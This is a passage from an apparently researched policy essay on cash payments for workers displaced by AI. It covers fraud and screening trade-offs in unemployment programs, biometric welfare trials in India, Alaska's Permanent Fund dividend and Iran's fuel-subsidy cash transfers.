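The other reply is to pay widely and tax the money back from people who don't need it, such as the well-paid engineer in the earlier example. Hanna and Olken's case against universal payments depends on poor countries being unable to do this. If the government can't see most people's incomes, a family near the bottom and a family well above the middle keep the same payment. Their results for Indonesia and Peru are therefore weak evidence about the United States, where the tax office sees most incomes.

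How much of the money a government recovers through tax depends on the income at which the tax starts. Under the AI Frontiers proposal, people who received insurance would repay some of it if they earned more than $400,000 a year within five years, which very few laid-off workers will. Paying Nadine's $600 a month to all 340 million Americans would cost about $2.4 trillion a year, so a government would have to recover most of it by taxing people with ordinary good salaries. The higher tax rates needed for a universal payment can discourage work, just as a benefit that shrinks with earnings can.

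The choice changes who bears the mistakes. If an office tests people before paying them, its errors fall on those with missing papers, irregular work or nobody to confirm why they lost a job. If it pays first and taxes later, most of its errors are overpayments to people with steady incomes, whom the tax office can find. Carl would get his $600 a month and pay much of it back in tax the following spring. Officials would often have to guess whether AI caused a job loss, so paying first is better in any country that can tax people like Carl.

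## Fraud, and honest people blocked by fraud checks

Paying first and taxing later works for Carl because the tax office knows who he is. It doesn't stop a thief who claims under somebody else's name. A government that pays millions of people has to stop such thieves before it sends the money, and some checks block far more honest people than others.

Theft from cash programs comes from claimants who lie about themselves, strangers who use stolen or invented identities, and insiders who handle the money. Lying claimants are a small problem in ordinary unemployment insurance, at least in California. LAO's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), a review by the state legislature's nonpartisan advisers, found that the most common overpayment goes to workers who take a new job and don't end their claim. Employers must report new hires, so the state can catch this fairly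 easily. Few workers lie about being unemployed, and fraudulent claims are probably less than 1% of the total. Strangers and insiders can take far more, because a stranger can file hundreds of claims and an insider can divert hundreds of payments.

### Stolen identities in the pandemic

In March 2020 Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for freelancers, gig workers and others whom ordinary unemployment insurance left out. On an ordinary claim, a state can ask the employer whether the person worked there and what she earned, but a self-employed person has no employer to ask. For the first nine months, according to GAO's *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance*, claimants vouched for their own work history, and the law did not require proof.

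States were also in a hurry. They received 8 million applications by the end of May 2020, and most states had begun paying by then. Only 35% of the states that GAO surveyed were checking government-issued identity documents in April, compared with 85% at the peak. States could backdate a claim to the day the claimant said they lost work, so a thief could collect several weeks' money at once. One state rejected a claim about a month after it came in because nobody had completed the identity check, but by then the claimant had received more than $9,000. Some states ran new checks only on new claims. One paid more than $13,000 over 65 weeks on a suspicious claim that had arrived a month before the state's identity checks began.

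One person pleaded guilty after submitting about 250 claims in several states using other people's details, and the court ordered repayment of $1.6 million. David Maimon, a criminologist who also works for the identity-checking company SentiLink, tracked how the methods spread on the messaging app Telegram. In testimony to Congress, Maimon (2026) reported about 340 posts on unemployment fraud in one week of August 2020 and more than 12,000 in one week of October.

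GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimated that US unemployment programs together lost between $100 billion and $135 billion to fraud from April 2020 to May 2023, or 11% to 15% of the benefits paid. The Labor Department thought this was probably too high, and GAO accepts that the full amount will probably never be known. By May 2023, states had identified only $5.3 billion of fraud and recovered $1.2 billion, about 1% of GAO's lower figure. The Labor Department estimated that nearly 36% of spending on Pandemic Unemployment Assistance was improper, according to Federal News Network. That share is much higher partly because improper payments include not only fraud but also payments that states could not document.

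California ran the federal programs alongside its own unemployment insurance, which makes the effect of the rules easier to see. By LAO's figures, suspected fraud was $18.7 billion of about $146 billion in federal benefits (13%) and $1.3 billion of about $35 billion in state benefits (4%). LAO thinks the state figure may be as low as $100 million (0.3%). Thieves concentrated on the federal money because it lacked the state program's basic safeguards.

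Displacement insurance would have the same weak point if it covered freelancers, as AI Frontiers proposes. In December 2020 Congress began requiring proof of past work, but states still had few ways to verify what a gig worker had earned. GAO found that one state had accepted a wage statement with several different fonts and someone else's Social Security number. A translator who has lost half her clients would have only her own invoices as proof, and a thief could forge similar ones.

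### Theft by staff in eastern Congo

GiveDirectly, the charity behind the Kenyan trial, lost money to fraud by its own employees in 2022. The charity sends each payment by phone to a SIM card registered in the recipient's name. Recipients normally register the card with an independent agent. In South Kivu, a province in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo, militia violence made it dangerous to travel to an agent, so the charity let its own staff register the cards.

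GiveDirectly's *Fraud in D.R.C* (2023) describes how some of the staff registered SIM cards in recipients' names, kept them, and put different cards in the recipients' phones. When payments began in late August, many went to the thieves. Separate teams were supposed to audit the payments and phone the families, but the main conspirators held senior posts and recruited people in each team, who suppressed the families' complaints. The conspirators also chose the most remote villages because people there were least likely to complain.

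In January 2023, newly hired auditors found signs of a similar scheme in another province, where payments had not yet started. GiveDirectly then stopped the South Kivu payments as well. Records from the phone company confirmed the theft. GiveDirectly eventually put the loss at just under $1.2 million, or 0.8% of the money it had delivered worldwide that year. It had recovered $11,500 by November 2023.

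This loss was a much smaller share of the budget than the American losses, but it fell entirely on families in extreme poverty. Eligible people may still get their money when a stranger cheats an unemployment office, but in South Kivu 1,900 families got nothing for five months, and then the whole program stopped for about a year. The New Humanitarian interviewed 12 victims for a report that The African Mirror reprinted as *GiveDirectly cash aid fraud led to broken families and mounting debts*. A mother of six said many people had borrowed money because they expected the payments. She would not give her name for fear of losing future aid. A complaint system is a weak safeguard if people think they could lose their next payment by complaining.

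GiveDirectly now sends recipients back to independent agents unless it has added extra controls. This protects the money better but is harder on recipients, who have to travel to the agents. GiveDirectly restarted payments in February 2024, one village at a time, and began repaying the families who had lost money.

### The arithmetic of screening

Checking claims before paying them can stop fraud, but even an accurate test flags many honest people when fraud is rare. Suppose an office receives a million claims, 2% of them fraudulent, and uses a computer test that catches 90% of the fraudulent claims but wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. The test flags 18,000 of the 20,000 fraudulent claims and 49,000 of the 980,000 honest ones, so about 73% of the 67,000 flagged claims are honest.

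Better tests help, though less than their accuracy suggests. Burris (2026), head of public-sector business at Socure, another company that sells identity checks, told Congress that Socure's models catch as much as 99% of fraud in some of the company's highest-risk populations while verifying as many as 98% of legitimate applicants. If a test did that well on the million claims and flagged the other 2% of honest applicants, about half of the flagged claims would still come from honest people.

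| Test | Fraudulent share of a million claims | Fraudulent claims stopped | Honest claims flagged | Honest share of flagged claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 2% | 18,000 | 49,000 | 73% |
| Best figures from Burris | 2% | 19,800 | 19,600 | 50% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 20% | 180,000 | 40,000 | 18% |

The last row applies the same test as the first to a program that thieves have attacked heavily, and most of the people it flags there are thieves. A check that made sense for a new program in the summer of 2020 could therefore do more harm than good in an established one. An office that doesn't know how much fraud it faces can't tell which case it is in.

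How much harm a wrong flag does depends on what the office does next. It might ask for one more document and keep paying in the meantime, which takes an honest person an hour or so and gives a thief another month's money. Freezing the payment does honest people much more harm. At Nadine's $600 a month, a two-month freeze would withhold about $59 million from the 49,000 honest people, while stopping the 18,000 thieves would save about $130 million over a year. The test is probably worth running, but some of the honest people whose payments are frozen will miss their rent.

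During the pandemic, California froze payments on 1.1 million claims it had flagged as possible fraud, without warning the claimants. LAO reported that more than 600,000 workers with legitimate claims later had their accounts unfrozen, after weeks of missed payments. At least 55% of the flagged claims were therefore legitimate. The true share was probably higher, because some people with legitimate claims will have given up, and others will have had no reason to reply because they had already used all their benefits. Counting everyone who doesn't reply as fraudulent makes a fraud check look more accurate than it is.

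### Michigan and Australia

Michigan went further and treated a computer's fraud flags as proof. Its unemployment agency used a $52 million system called MiDAS to look for improper payments. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the system produced 62,784 fraud findings against 49,910 people, and a later review reversed 85% of the findings, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that the state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's findings and that it had automatically imposed large fines.

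A lawsuit alleged that Michigan's unemployment insurance agency took money from people before they had a fair chance to respond. The state agreed to settle for $20 million (State of Michigan, 2022). The case covered about 3,000 people, and a court approved the settlement only in January 2024, more than eight years after the last of the false findings (Carr, 2024). A test that is wrong 85% of the time might still be useful for choosing which files a caseworker should read, but Michigan was wrong to act on the results without a caseworker's review.

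Australia's Robodebt scheme had both a faulty rule and too little human review. From 2015, the government compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. When the two didn't seem to match, the government often divided the yearly income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight. Anyone who disagreed had to find old payslips to show what they had actually earned.

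That method would go wrong for the people Nadine's scheme is meant to help, because averaging works for people with steady pay and they have just lost their jobs. Suppose Nadine earns $3,400 a month from January to September, loses her job, and correctly claims $600 for each of the last three months. Her income for the year is $30,600, which averages $2,550 a month. That is above the $2,500 limit, so the computer would classify all three payments as overpayments and bill her $1,800.

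In 2020 the Australian government agreed to repay A$721 million that it had collected on 470,000 debts. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal."

An agency can also refuse honest claims routinely. LAO found that claimants who appeal against California's unemployment office win more than half the time, compared with less than a quarter in the rest of the country, and it estimated that wrongful refusals leave $500 million to $1 billion unpaid each year. This is partly because employers fund the program. An employer's tax rises when its former workers claim, so employers have a reason to dispute claims, and the office treats employers as its main customers. An insurance scheme funded by higher contributions from companies that use more AI could create the same pressure if a company's rate also depended on how many of its former workers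 claimed.

### Fingerprints in two Indian states

The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar ran two large randomized trials in India that tested whether fingerprint checks stop theft and how they affect honest people.

In the Indian state of Jharkhand, poor households buy subsidized grain from licensed local shops, and some shop owners sell part of the grain on the side. From 2016 the state required households to confirm their identity with a fingerprint matched against Aadhaar, the national identity database. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2022), in *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs*, report that a lottery decided which of 132 areas got the fingerprint machines first. The machines did not reduce theft. Households lost about 20% of the grain they were entitled to with or without the machines, and households in areas with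 machines made more wasted trips to the shop. The value of grain received fell by about 10% for households that had not yet linked their ration cards to Aadhaar.

The fingerprint machines failed because they addressed the wrong kind of theft. They stop a shop owner from claiming grain for a customer who doesn't exist, but not from scanning a real customer's finger and handing over 8 kilograms instead of 10.

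In July 2017 the state began using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send. A shop that recorded sales of 70 kilograms out of 100 would get 70 the next month. The value of grain the state sent out fell by 31% in the first month. The economists attribute about 70% of that drop to less theft and the other 30% to grain that honest households lost. The chance that a household got no rice or wheat at all rose by 10 percentage points. The state had assumed that shops still held all the unrecorded grain from the previous eight to ten months. Much of it had probably gone already, so some shops received too little to serve their customers. After complaints from shops and households, the state suspended the policy and later brought back a milder version.

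*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports that between 1.5 and 2 million people lost access to their rations at some point during the reforms. The state had also canceled the ration cards of supposed "ghosts." The Wire reported that, according to the economists' survey, close to 88% of the canceled cards belonged to genuine households. The state could have presented all of those cancellations as prevented fraud.

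Critics led by the economist Jean Drèze argued in Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion* that the trial showed harm without benefit, and that the researchers' summaries were misleading because they gave too much weight to a short-lived second stage. The researchers defended their interpretation. Both sides agree that the fingerprint machines brought no benefit until the state acted on their records, so they mostly disagree about how much weight to give a brief fall in theft compared with the rations people lost.

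Andhra Pradesh used a similar technology with much better results. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) tested fingerprint-linked smartcards across 157 subdistricts with 19 million people. The cards delivered pensions, discussed earlier, and wages from a public works program that guarantees rural households 100 days of paid work a year. Officials had been recording work nobody did and keeping the wages. The cards cut the share of wage money that went missing by 41%, and households' earnings from the program rose by 24% although the government spent no more. Workers also got their money sooner. Access did not fall, and more than 90% of the people who used the new system preferred it.

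The cards brought paying agents into the villages, which explains why money arrived faster, even for people without a card. But theft fell only among people who had a card, which suggests that the fingerprint reduced it.

Muralidharan and colleagues think the two states' results differed mainly because their governments wanted different things. Jharkhand wanted to save money, and it covered more than 90% of shops within six months, when about 23% of recipients had not yet linked their cards. Andhra Pradesh wanted more of its existing spending to reach recipients. It introduced the cards over several years, never made them compulsory, and let local officials approve a payment when a fingerprint didn't work. Only about half of payments went through the new system after two years, so a stricter version might have stopped more theft, but it might also have left more people without money.

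Political leaders in Andhra Pradesh nearly scrapped the program anyway. Local officials who could no longer skim wages sent in reports of breakdowns and inconvenience, and the leaders had no easy way to tell these from real complaints. In Jharkhand, by contrast, officials discounted true reports of hunger as activists' exaggeration. The household surveys settled the matter in both states by comparing what the government had sent with what people had received.

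### Identity theft with AI

By 2026, AI had made identity fraud faster and cheaper. *AI and the Risks of Social Security Fraud* (2026), from the US nonprofit Identity Theft Resource Center, warns in general terms that criminals use AI to impersonate real people and officials and to invent people who don't exist. Burris told Congress that creating a convincing false identity used to take a skilled criminal days, but now takes minutes and costs almost nothing. His company tracked one group that invented 24,148 identities and made 35,894 applications to government and commercial targets within about 30 days. That is far more than the 250 claims in the pandemic case, though he did not say how many of the applications succeeded. Maimon testified that AI-generated faces and documents can now get past some remote identity checks.

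Both men work for companies that sell identity checks, so they gain if Congress is alarmed. Neither gave a total for how much AI has added to theft. Burris cited GAO's estimate that the federal government loses $233 billion to $521 billion a year to fraud, and suggested that losses may now be double or triple that. GAO's estimate uses data from 2018 to 2022, mostly before criminals had these tools, so it doesn't measure AI's effect since then.

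The direction of change is still clear enough to plan for. If false claims become easier to make, the fraudulent share of claims would rise, and if they become more convincing, a test would catch a smaller share of them. If the test in the first row of the table caught only 60% of fraud, it would stop 12,000 thieves and still flag 49,000 honest people. The usual response is a stricter test. Maimon recommends relying more on things that criminals can't easily fake, such as a long record in official data. That would probably work well for a 50-year-old with a mortgage. But Burris notes that young people, recent immigrants and people in rural areas often have thin commercial records, and a graduate who has never had a job would have little commercial or official history. An office also has to tell a thief's software from an AI agent that a recipient has authorized to act for her.

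Agencies can use AI for their own checks too. In *Fraud and Improper Payments*, GAO's chief scientist, Thomas, told Congress that AI can help them sift through large volumes of data if the data are good and a person stays involved in the decisions. Michigan had neither current AI nor a person involved in the decisions, and better software would not have fixed the lack of human involvement.

### What remains when everyone qualifies

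With a universal payment, people have no reason to lie about their income, whether they have a job or why they lost one. Carl has nothing to hide, and nobody needs to examine the translator's invoices. Skimming is also easier to notice, because every recipient knows what everyone else should get.

Identity thieves would also have more trouble. In 2020 a thief could claim unemployment money in the name of someone who still had a job, and the victim, who wasn't expecting a payment, might not find out for months. If every adult expects $600 on the first of the month, a victim will notice at once that it hasn't come. The office can learn from her complaint that two people are using one identity, if someone answers the phone and doesn't start by suspecting her.

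That protection doesn't cover the dead, people who never existed, or people registered twice, since nobody complains on their behalf. Thomas reports that GAO's preliminary matching of records found more than 58,000 dead people among those who received a health insurance tax credit in 2023, about 0.4% of recipients. About 7,000 of them had died before they were enrolled. About 3 million Americans die each year, so a universal payment of $600 a month that continued for two months after each death would waste about $3.6 billion a year, or 0.15% of the payment's $2.4 trillion annual cost. Matching records can reduce that waste without requiring living recipients to do anything. But the law that makes the Social Security Administration share its full death records with the Treasury's payment-checking system expires in December 2026, and GAO has been asking Congress since 2022 to make it permanent.

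Fake identities are the larger danger, because criminals can now produce them in bulk and each one would be worth $7,200 a year for as long as it stayed on the list. Muralidharan and colleagues point out that where the problem is false names, it may be enough to confirm each person once, or every few years, instead of at every payment. A universal payment program could confirm people when they join the list and again when their payment is redirected to a new account, which is also when an insider or a stranger would try to take it over.

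People who fail even that one check would still need another way to get paid. In Jharkhand the backup was a password sent by text message, which didn't help people without a phone. Andhra Pradesh let a trusted local official vouch for people who failed its check. That gives the official a chance to steal, as GiveDirectly's staff did in South Kivu, so someone outside the official's office has to call a sample of recipients each month and ask whether they got the money.

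## Alaska's oil dividend since 1982

Supporters of paying dividends from a public fund often expect them to outlast ordinary welfare payments, because people receive them as owners and politicians may hesitate to take them away. Alaska, which has paid its residents from an oil fund every year since 1982, is the best test of that idea.

### Savings and earnings

In 1969 oil companies paid Alaska about $900 million for drilling leases, and legislators soon spent it. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution so that at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties and similar income would go into a permanent fund. The first deposit, in 1977, was $734,000. By mid-2026 the fund held $91.9 billion, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026).

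The fund has two parts. The constitution bars legislators from spending the principal, which holds the royalties and any earnings they have chosen to add. Investment profits go into an earnings reserve, which a simple majority of legislators can spend, according to *APFC Releases 2025 Annual Report* (2025) from the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, the state company that manages the fund. By the corporation's figures, $70.7 billion of the fund's $80.5 billion was principal in June 2024. Dividends come from the earnings reserve, which held the other 12% or so.

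The constitution protects the principal but not its buying power. Legislators have to move earnings into the principal to keep up with prices, and at 3% inflation $70.7 billion would need about $2.1 billion a year. In the 2026 fiscal year they made no such transfer for the second year running, although the fund earned a record $8.2 billion, according to Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026). Those earnings are still in the fund, but a later legislature can spend them.

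A formula in state law sets the dividend. Officials add up the fund's income over five years, take 21% of the total, halve it, subtract the program's costs and divide the rest by the number of eligible applicants. If the fund had earned $23 billion over five years, about $2.4 billion would be available before costs, or almost $3,900 each for 620,000 people. Using five years of income softens the effect of a single bad year but not of a long slump. The dividend fell from $1,964 in 2000 to $846 in 2005 without any politician cutting it.

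### Who counts as an Alaskan

The first dividend law, passed in 1980, would have paid each adult $50 for every year of residence since Alaska became a state in 1959. Payments would have ranged from $50 for a one-year resident to $1,050 for someone who had lived there since statehood. Residents who had moved to Alaska in 1978 sued, and in June 1982 the US Supreme Court struck the plan down in *Zobel v. Williams*, with one justice dissenting.

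Alaska had argued that larger payments for longer residence would encourage people to stay and to manage the fund prudently. The Court replied that rewarding years of residence before the law existed could do neither. It also held that rewarding residents for their past contributions was not a legitimate aim, because a state could use the same reasoning to ration its other benefits by length of residence. Alaska switched to equal payments, including for children, and sent out the first payments, of $1,000 each, that year.

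A state can still require proof of residence, and Alaska requires a full calendar year of it. But under *Zobel*, a state can't pay established residents more than recent arrivals. That matters for AI dividends, which Sanders and others justify by the public's contribution to training the models. Taken literally, that argument would give a bigger share to people who wrote more or had lived in the country longer, and a state that adopted it would conflict with *Zobel*. Congress has more freedom than the states, particularly over noncitizens, so a federal dividend could probably make immigrants wait several years. Alaska pays permanent residents and refugees.

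### Who gets paid

Alaskans must apply for the dividend every year between January 1 and March 31. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments* shows that the state paid 624,489 people in 2024, or 84% of its population, down from 93% in 2000. These shares understate take-up among eligible people, because the population includes people who aren't entitled to the money, such as recent arrivals and prisoners serving felony sentences. Still, the state received about 75,000 fewer applications than it had people in 2024, when the payment was $1,702. South Korea's much smaller vouchers, which were easier to claim, reached nearly everyone.

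Applicants must intend to stay in Alaska indefinitely. Anyone who was away for more than 180 days of the previous year loses the dividend unless the reason is on an approved list, which includes college, military service and medical treatment. People on long approved absences must also come back for at least 72 hours in a row every two years and 30 days in total every five years, according to the division's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

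In 2023, staff marked 181,499 of 674,728 applications for review, according to the division's *Annual Report 2023*. They approved three-quarters of those and denied 23,388, about 3.5% of all applications, with 14,375 still undecided. The division doesn't break the denials down by reason, but individual appeals to the Alaska Office of Administrative Hearings give some idea. In *In the Matter of B.D.*, the division had denied a woman's claim because it found that she had moved away and voted in another state, which is the kind of case the rule is for. In another case, the division had credited the applicant with 28 of the required 30 days in Alaska, a count that left out travel in 2023. A third applicant reached the post office too late for a postmark on Saturday, March 30, 2024. The post office was closed on Sunday, the day of the deadline, and the division refused her application because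 it was postmarked Monday, April 1.

The division decided 2,944 informal appeals for the 2023 dividend and reversed its denial in 1,616 of them, or 55%. An appeal costs $25 unless the applicant is poor enough for a waiver. Those who appeal probably have better cases than those who don't, but there were about eight times as many denials as appeals, so some people with good cases probably gave up.

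Administering the program cost only $8.7 million in 2023, about 1% of the money paid out, or $13 an application. The state set aside another $17.8 million so that people on public assistance would not lose benefits because of the dividend. Creditors took about $41 million, or 5% of the total. Government agencies can seize a whole dividend for debts such as unpaid child support, and other creditors can take up to 80%. These deductions, together with any gifts people had pledged to charity, left 2,788 people with nothing. Any AI payout would need its own rule on debts, since the people it is meant for are likely to have fallen behind on bills.

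Because the dividend has no income test, the main opportunity for fraud is lying about residency. In 2023 the division compared applicants' addresses with postal records, flagged 839 applications, and had denied 486 of them by the time it reported. Investigators received 420 tips about fraud and found nothing wrong in 265 cases. There were 28 convictions that year, and courts ordered $80,144 in restitution, about 0.01% of the $824 million in dividends. These figures cover only detected fraud, but they are far smaller than the losses from pandemic unemployment benefits.

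A Philadelphia man who used stolen identities to apply for Alaska's 2022 dividends was sentenced to a year and a half in prison, according to an FBI summary carried by Newsroom America. The state and the FBI stopped $22,988 in payments, equal to seven dividends at that year's $3,284. Each stolen identity can bring in only one payment a year, and the state usually has earlier applications to compare with a new one. A monthly payment of $600 would be a much more lucrative target. The state has since hired an AI consultancy, Saige, to speed up reviews and strengthen fraud checks, Alaska Business Magazine reports.

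### Whether the dividend changes work

Nearly everyone in Alaska gets the dividend, so economists can't simply compare residents who receive it with residents who don't. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) instead compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that together resembled it before the dividend began, a method called synthetic control. For employment, the best match to Alaska's jobs, industries, ages and education in 1977–1981 was a mix of Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. If Alaska later diverged from this mix, the dividend might be the reason.

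From 1982 to 2014, the share of Alaskans with a job was on average 0.1 percentage points higher than in the comparison mix. To see how large a gap chance alone could produce, Jones and Marinescu repeated the comparison 1,836 times, for every state and many starting years. About 94% of these runs gave a larger gap than Alaska's. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, from about 10% of the population aged 16 and over, and only 2% of the runs gave a gap that large. Most of the rise seems to have been among married women.

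The part-time result is weaker than the employment result. When Jones and Marinescu used the same mix of states for both outcomes, the rise in part-time work shrank to 1.1 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant, while employment appeared to rise by 3.2 points.

Jones and Marinescu think the dividend has two effects on employment that roughly cancel out. Studies of lottery winners suggest that this much extra income should lower employment by about 1.7 percentage points. But Alaskans spend much of the money locally, which should create enough jobs to raise employment by about 1 point. Consistent with this, they found no drop in jobs at businesses that serve local customers and a drop of 4.8 points in industries that sell elsewhere, although their comparison states matched Alaska poorly on both measures.

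The finding of "no effect" on employment is imprecise. The plausible range runs from a fall of 3 percentage points to a rise of 3.3, which includes the whole drop that the lottery studies predict. The annual dividend averaged about $1,500 a person in 2010 dollars, a small fraction of the $12,000 a year in the OpenResearch trial. Alaska's program is still useful for studying long-term effects, because the payment had no end date and residents had decades to adjust to it. The data suggest that a small permanent payment is unlikely to cause a large fall in employment, but they can't show much more than that.

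### The cuts since 2016

Until 2015 the state paid the full dividend set by its formula, and voters defended it. In 1999, with oil as low as $9 a barrel, the state asked them whether the government could spend some of the fund's earnings. The governor and many other officials campaigned for a yes, but nearly 84% voted no.

The price of Alaskan oil fell from an average of about $108 a barrel in the 2014 fiscal year to $50 in 2017, and state revenue dropped by about 80%. Alaska had abolished its income tax in 1980, so it had few other sources of money. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend money, and residents got $1,022 each instead of about $2,052. The Associated Press (2017) reported that Walker called the veto by far the hardest decision he had made as governor, but said it was necessary to ensure future dividends.

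State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued over the veto. Alaska's constitution bars the state from reserving revenue for one purpose in advance, and the dispute was over whether the 1976 amendment had lifted that ban for the fund's income. The amendment sends the income to the state's general account "unless otherwise provided by law." According to the Anchorage Daily News (2017), Wielechowski argued that the dividend law did provide otherwise, so the money should go to residents automatically and the governor could not veto it. The Alaska Supreme Court upheld the veto in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). Under the ruling, legislators have to approve the dividend each year like any other spending, and the governor can cut what they approve. The formula stayed in the law, but legislators and the governor did not have to follow it.

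Since 2018, a further law has let the state draw about 5% of the fund's average value over five earlier years to pay for both dividends and public services each year. In the 2026 fiscal year the draw was $3.8 billion, which was about 4% of the fund's value because the fund has grown since the years in the average. It supplied about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue. The limit protects the fund from hasty spending, but it is an ordinary law that a later majority can change. The law doesn't set how much of the draw goes to residents, so the Legislature fights over that every year.

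In 2025, the old formula would have paid residents about $3,800 each, according to Fortune (2025), or about $2.4 billion of the $3.8 billion draw. Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed a dividend of about that size, which would have required more than $1.5 billion from the state's main savings account outside the fund, over half its balance, according to KTOO's *2025 PFD applications are open now through March 31* (2025). Legislators had recently followed an informal rule that gave residents a quarter of the draw, including in 2024. In 2025 they instead approved $1,000 each. That totaled $685 million, or 18% of the draw, based on figures in the Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025).

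| Year | Paid to each person | In 2025 dollars | How the state set the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | $331 | $1,027 | Formula |
| 2000 | $1,964 | $3,672 | Formula |
| 2015 | $2,072 | $2,814 | Formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | $1,371 | Veto (formula: about $2,052) |
| 2017 | $1,100 | $1,445 | Legislature (formula: over $2,300) |
| 2018 | $1,600 | $2,051 | Legislature (formula: about $2,700) |
| 2022 | $3,284 | $3,613 | Legislature, including a $662 energy payment |
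| 2024 | $1,702 | About $1,750 | Legislature, including a $298 energy payment |
| 2025 | $1,000 | $1,000 | Legislature (formula: about $3,800) |
| 2026 | $1,200 | About $1,165, if prices rose 3% | Legislature, including a $200 energy payment |

The 2025 dividend of $1,000 was the smallest ever after inflation, according to KTOO's *Hey Alaskans, it’s time to file for your PFD*. Without its energy payment, the 2026 dividend would also have been $1,000, which is worth even less after another year of inflation. In 2025 dollars, the average payment was about $2,170 from 1983 to 2015 and about $1,720 from 2016 to 2025. Excluding 2022, when oil prices were high, the average for the later period was about $1,510.

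Elections also seem to affect the size of the dividend. The Juneau Empire reports that legislators have approved larger dividends in election years since 2020. The payments in 2022, 2024 and 2026 averaged about $2,060, against $1,140 in 2021, 2023 and 2025. Extra oil money doesn't always raise the dividend. War pushed up the price of oil in 2026 and brought Alaska nearly $600 million more than expected, of which schools were to get $115 million, according to *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus* (Smith, 2026). The dividend did not change, though the windfall could have paid each of the year's nearly 600,000 recipients about another $1,000.

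### A safe fund and an unsafe payment

The fund itself has done what voters wanted in 1976. It was worth $53.7 billion in July 2015, and by mid-2026 it had grown by about a fifth after inflation, even as the state began to rely on it for revenue. Legislators can't spend the principal, so when the budget runs short they take more of the earnings and leave less for the dividend. In 2025 the dividend was the state's third-largest expense, after education and health, which made it an obvious place to cut.

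Cutting an equal payment works like a tax of the same amount on everybody. In 2025 the gap between the formula and the actual dividend was about $2,800 a person, or $11,200 for a family of four, whatever its income. An income tax that raised the same sum would have taken far more from high earners. Walker's defense still has some merit, because the money paid for schools and health care that poor families use, and spending down the fund to keep dividends high would have left less for later residents. But the choice between a smaller dividend and a new tax was political, and residents had no special say in it as owners of the fund.

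The dividend has also lasted, unlike many cash programs. Alaska has paid it every year for 45 years, while Alberta, which also has an oil fund, has sent its residents cash only once. Politicians would not dare abolish a payment that goes to nearly every voter, but they have reduced it.

A state that wanted to protect the payment as well as the fund could guarantee residents a minimum share in its constitution, as Wielechowski hoped the 1976 amendment had done. After a crash, the state would then have to raise taxes or cut services. If an AI fund crashed during a period of layoffs, the pressure to take money from the dividend would be strongest when people needed it most. Sanders's bill doesn't even include a formula for dividing the payout between residents and public services. Alaska's fund is worth about $124,000 per resident, six times what Sanders's fund would hold per American, and in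 2026 the state paid each recipient $1,200.

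## Why other national payments lasted, shrank or ended

Alaska's politicians have cut the dividend but never abolished it. Governments elsewhere have abolished payments, and some have let them shrink without voting for a cut.

A payment can fail in three ways. A government can repeal it or let it expire. It can keep paying the same sum while prices rise, so the money buys less each year. Or it can limit the payment to fewer people. The loss to inflation is the easiest to overlook. If Nadine's $600 a month never changed and prices rose 3% a year, after ten years it would buy what $446 buys now.

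### Iran's cash for fuel subsidies

Before December 2010, gasoline in Iran cost the equivalent of 10 US cents a litre. By official estimates, subsidies on fuel, bread and other goods cost more than $100 billion a year, and 70% of that went to 30% of the population, because richer people used more. The government then raised prices by 75% for some items and 2,000% for others, and paid people cash to compensate.

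This history of Iran's payments up to 2018 draws mainly on *Universal Basic Income by Default* (Karshenas and Tabatabai, 2019). In 2008 officials asked households to report their incomes and assets and sorted them into three groups, planning to pay nothing to the richest. So many people protested about the group they were put in that the government dropped the plan and declared everyone eligible. The payments reached 73 million people in 2011, about 90% of the population, according to *Social protection in Iran* (Haji Hosseini and Bilo, 2022).

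The payment was 455,000 rials a month per person, or about $45, and went into the bank account of the head of the household. For a household of average size, this came to two-thirds of the minimum wage. For the poorest tenth of rural households, it equaled about 80% of spending. Poverty and inequality fell in the first year. A study that Karshenas and Tabatabai cite found that the cash did not reduce work among the poorest 40% in the early months. People in their twenties did work less, possibly because more of them were studying.

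The payment was larger than its funding could support. The law capped what the government could raise from higher prices in the first year at an amount that would have paid for about $17 a person a month. The government waited until the last quarter of the year to start, collected much of the amount allowed for the year in three months, and set the payment as if that income would continue. The office in charge ran a deficit of 25% in its first year and covered it with money from the central bank. Parliament had meant half of the proceeds to go to businesses and public investment, but households got about 90%.

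International sanctions tightened, the currency fell, and inflation passed 40% in 2012–13. The payment stayed at 455,000 rials for more than eleven years, until May 2022. By 2017 it had lost about 70% of its buying power inside Iran. Its dollar value fell further over the next few years as the rial collapsed.

| Date | Monthly payment per person | Approximate value | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
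| December 2010 | 455,000 rials | $45 | Nearly everyone |
| End of 2018 | 455,000 rials | Under $5 | Nearly everyone |
| 2021 | 455,000 rials | $1.50 | About 93% of households |
| May 2022 | 3 or 4 million rials | $10 or $14 | All but the richest tenth |
| April 2025 | 3 or 4 million rials | $3.75 or $5 | Close to 80 million people |
| January 2026 | Food credit of 10 million rials, besides the cash | $7, besides the cash | Nearly 80 million people for the credit, over 70 million for the cash |

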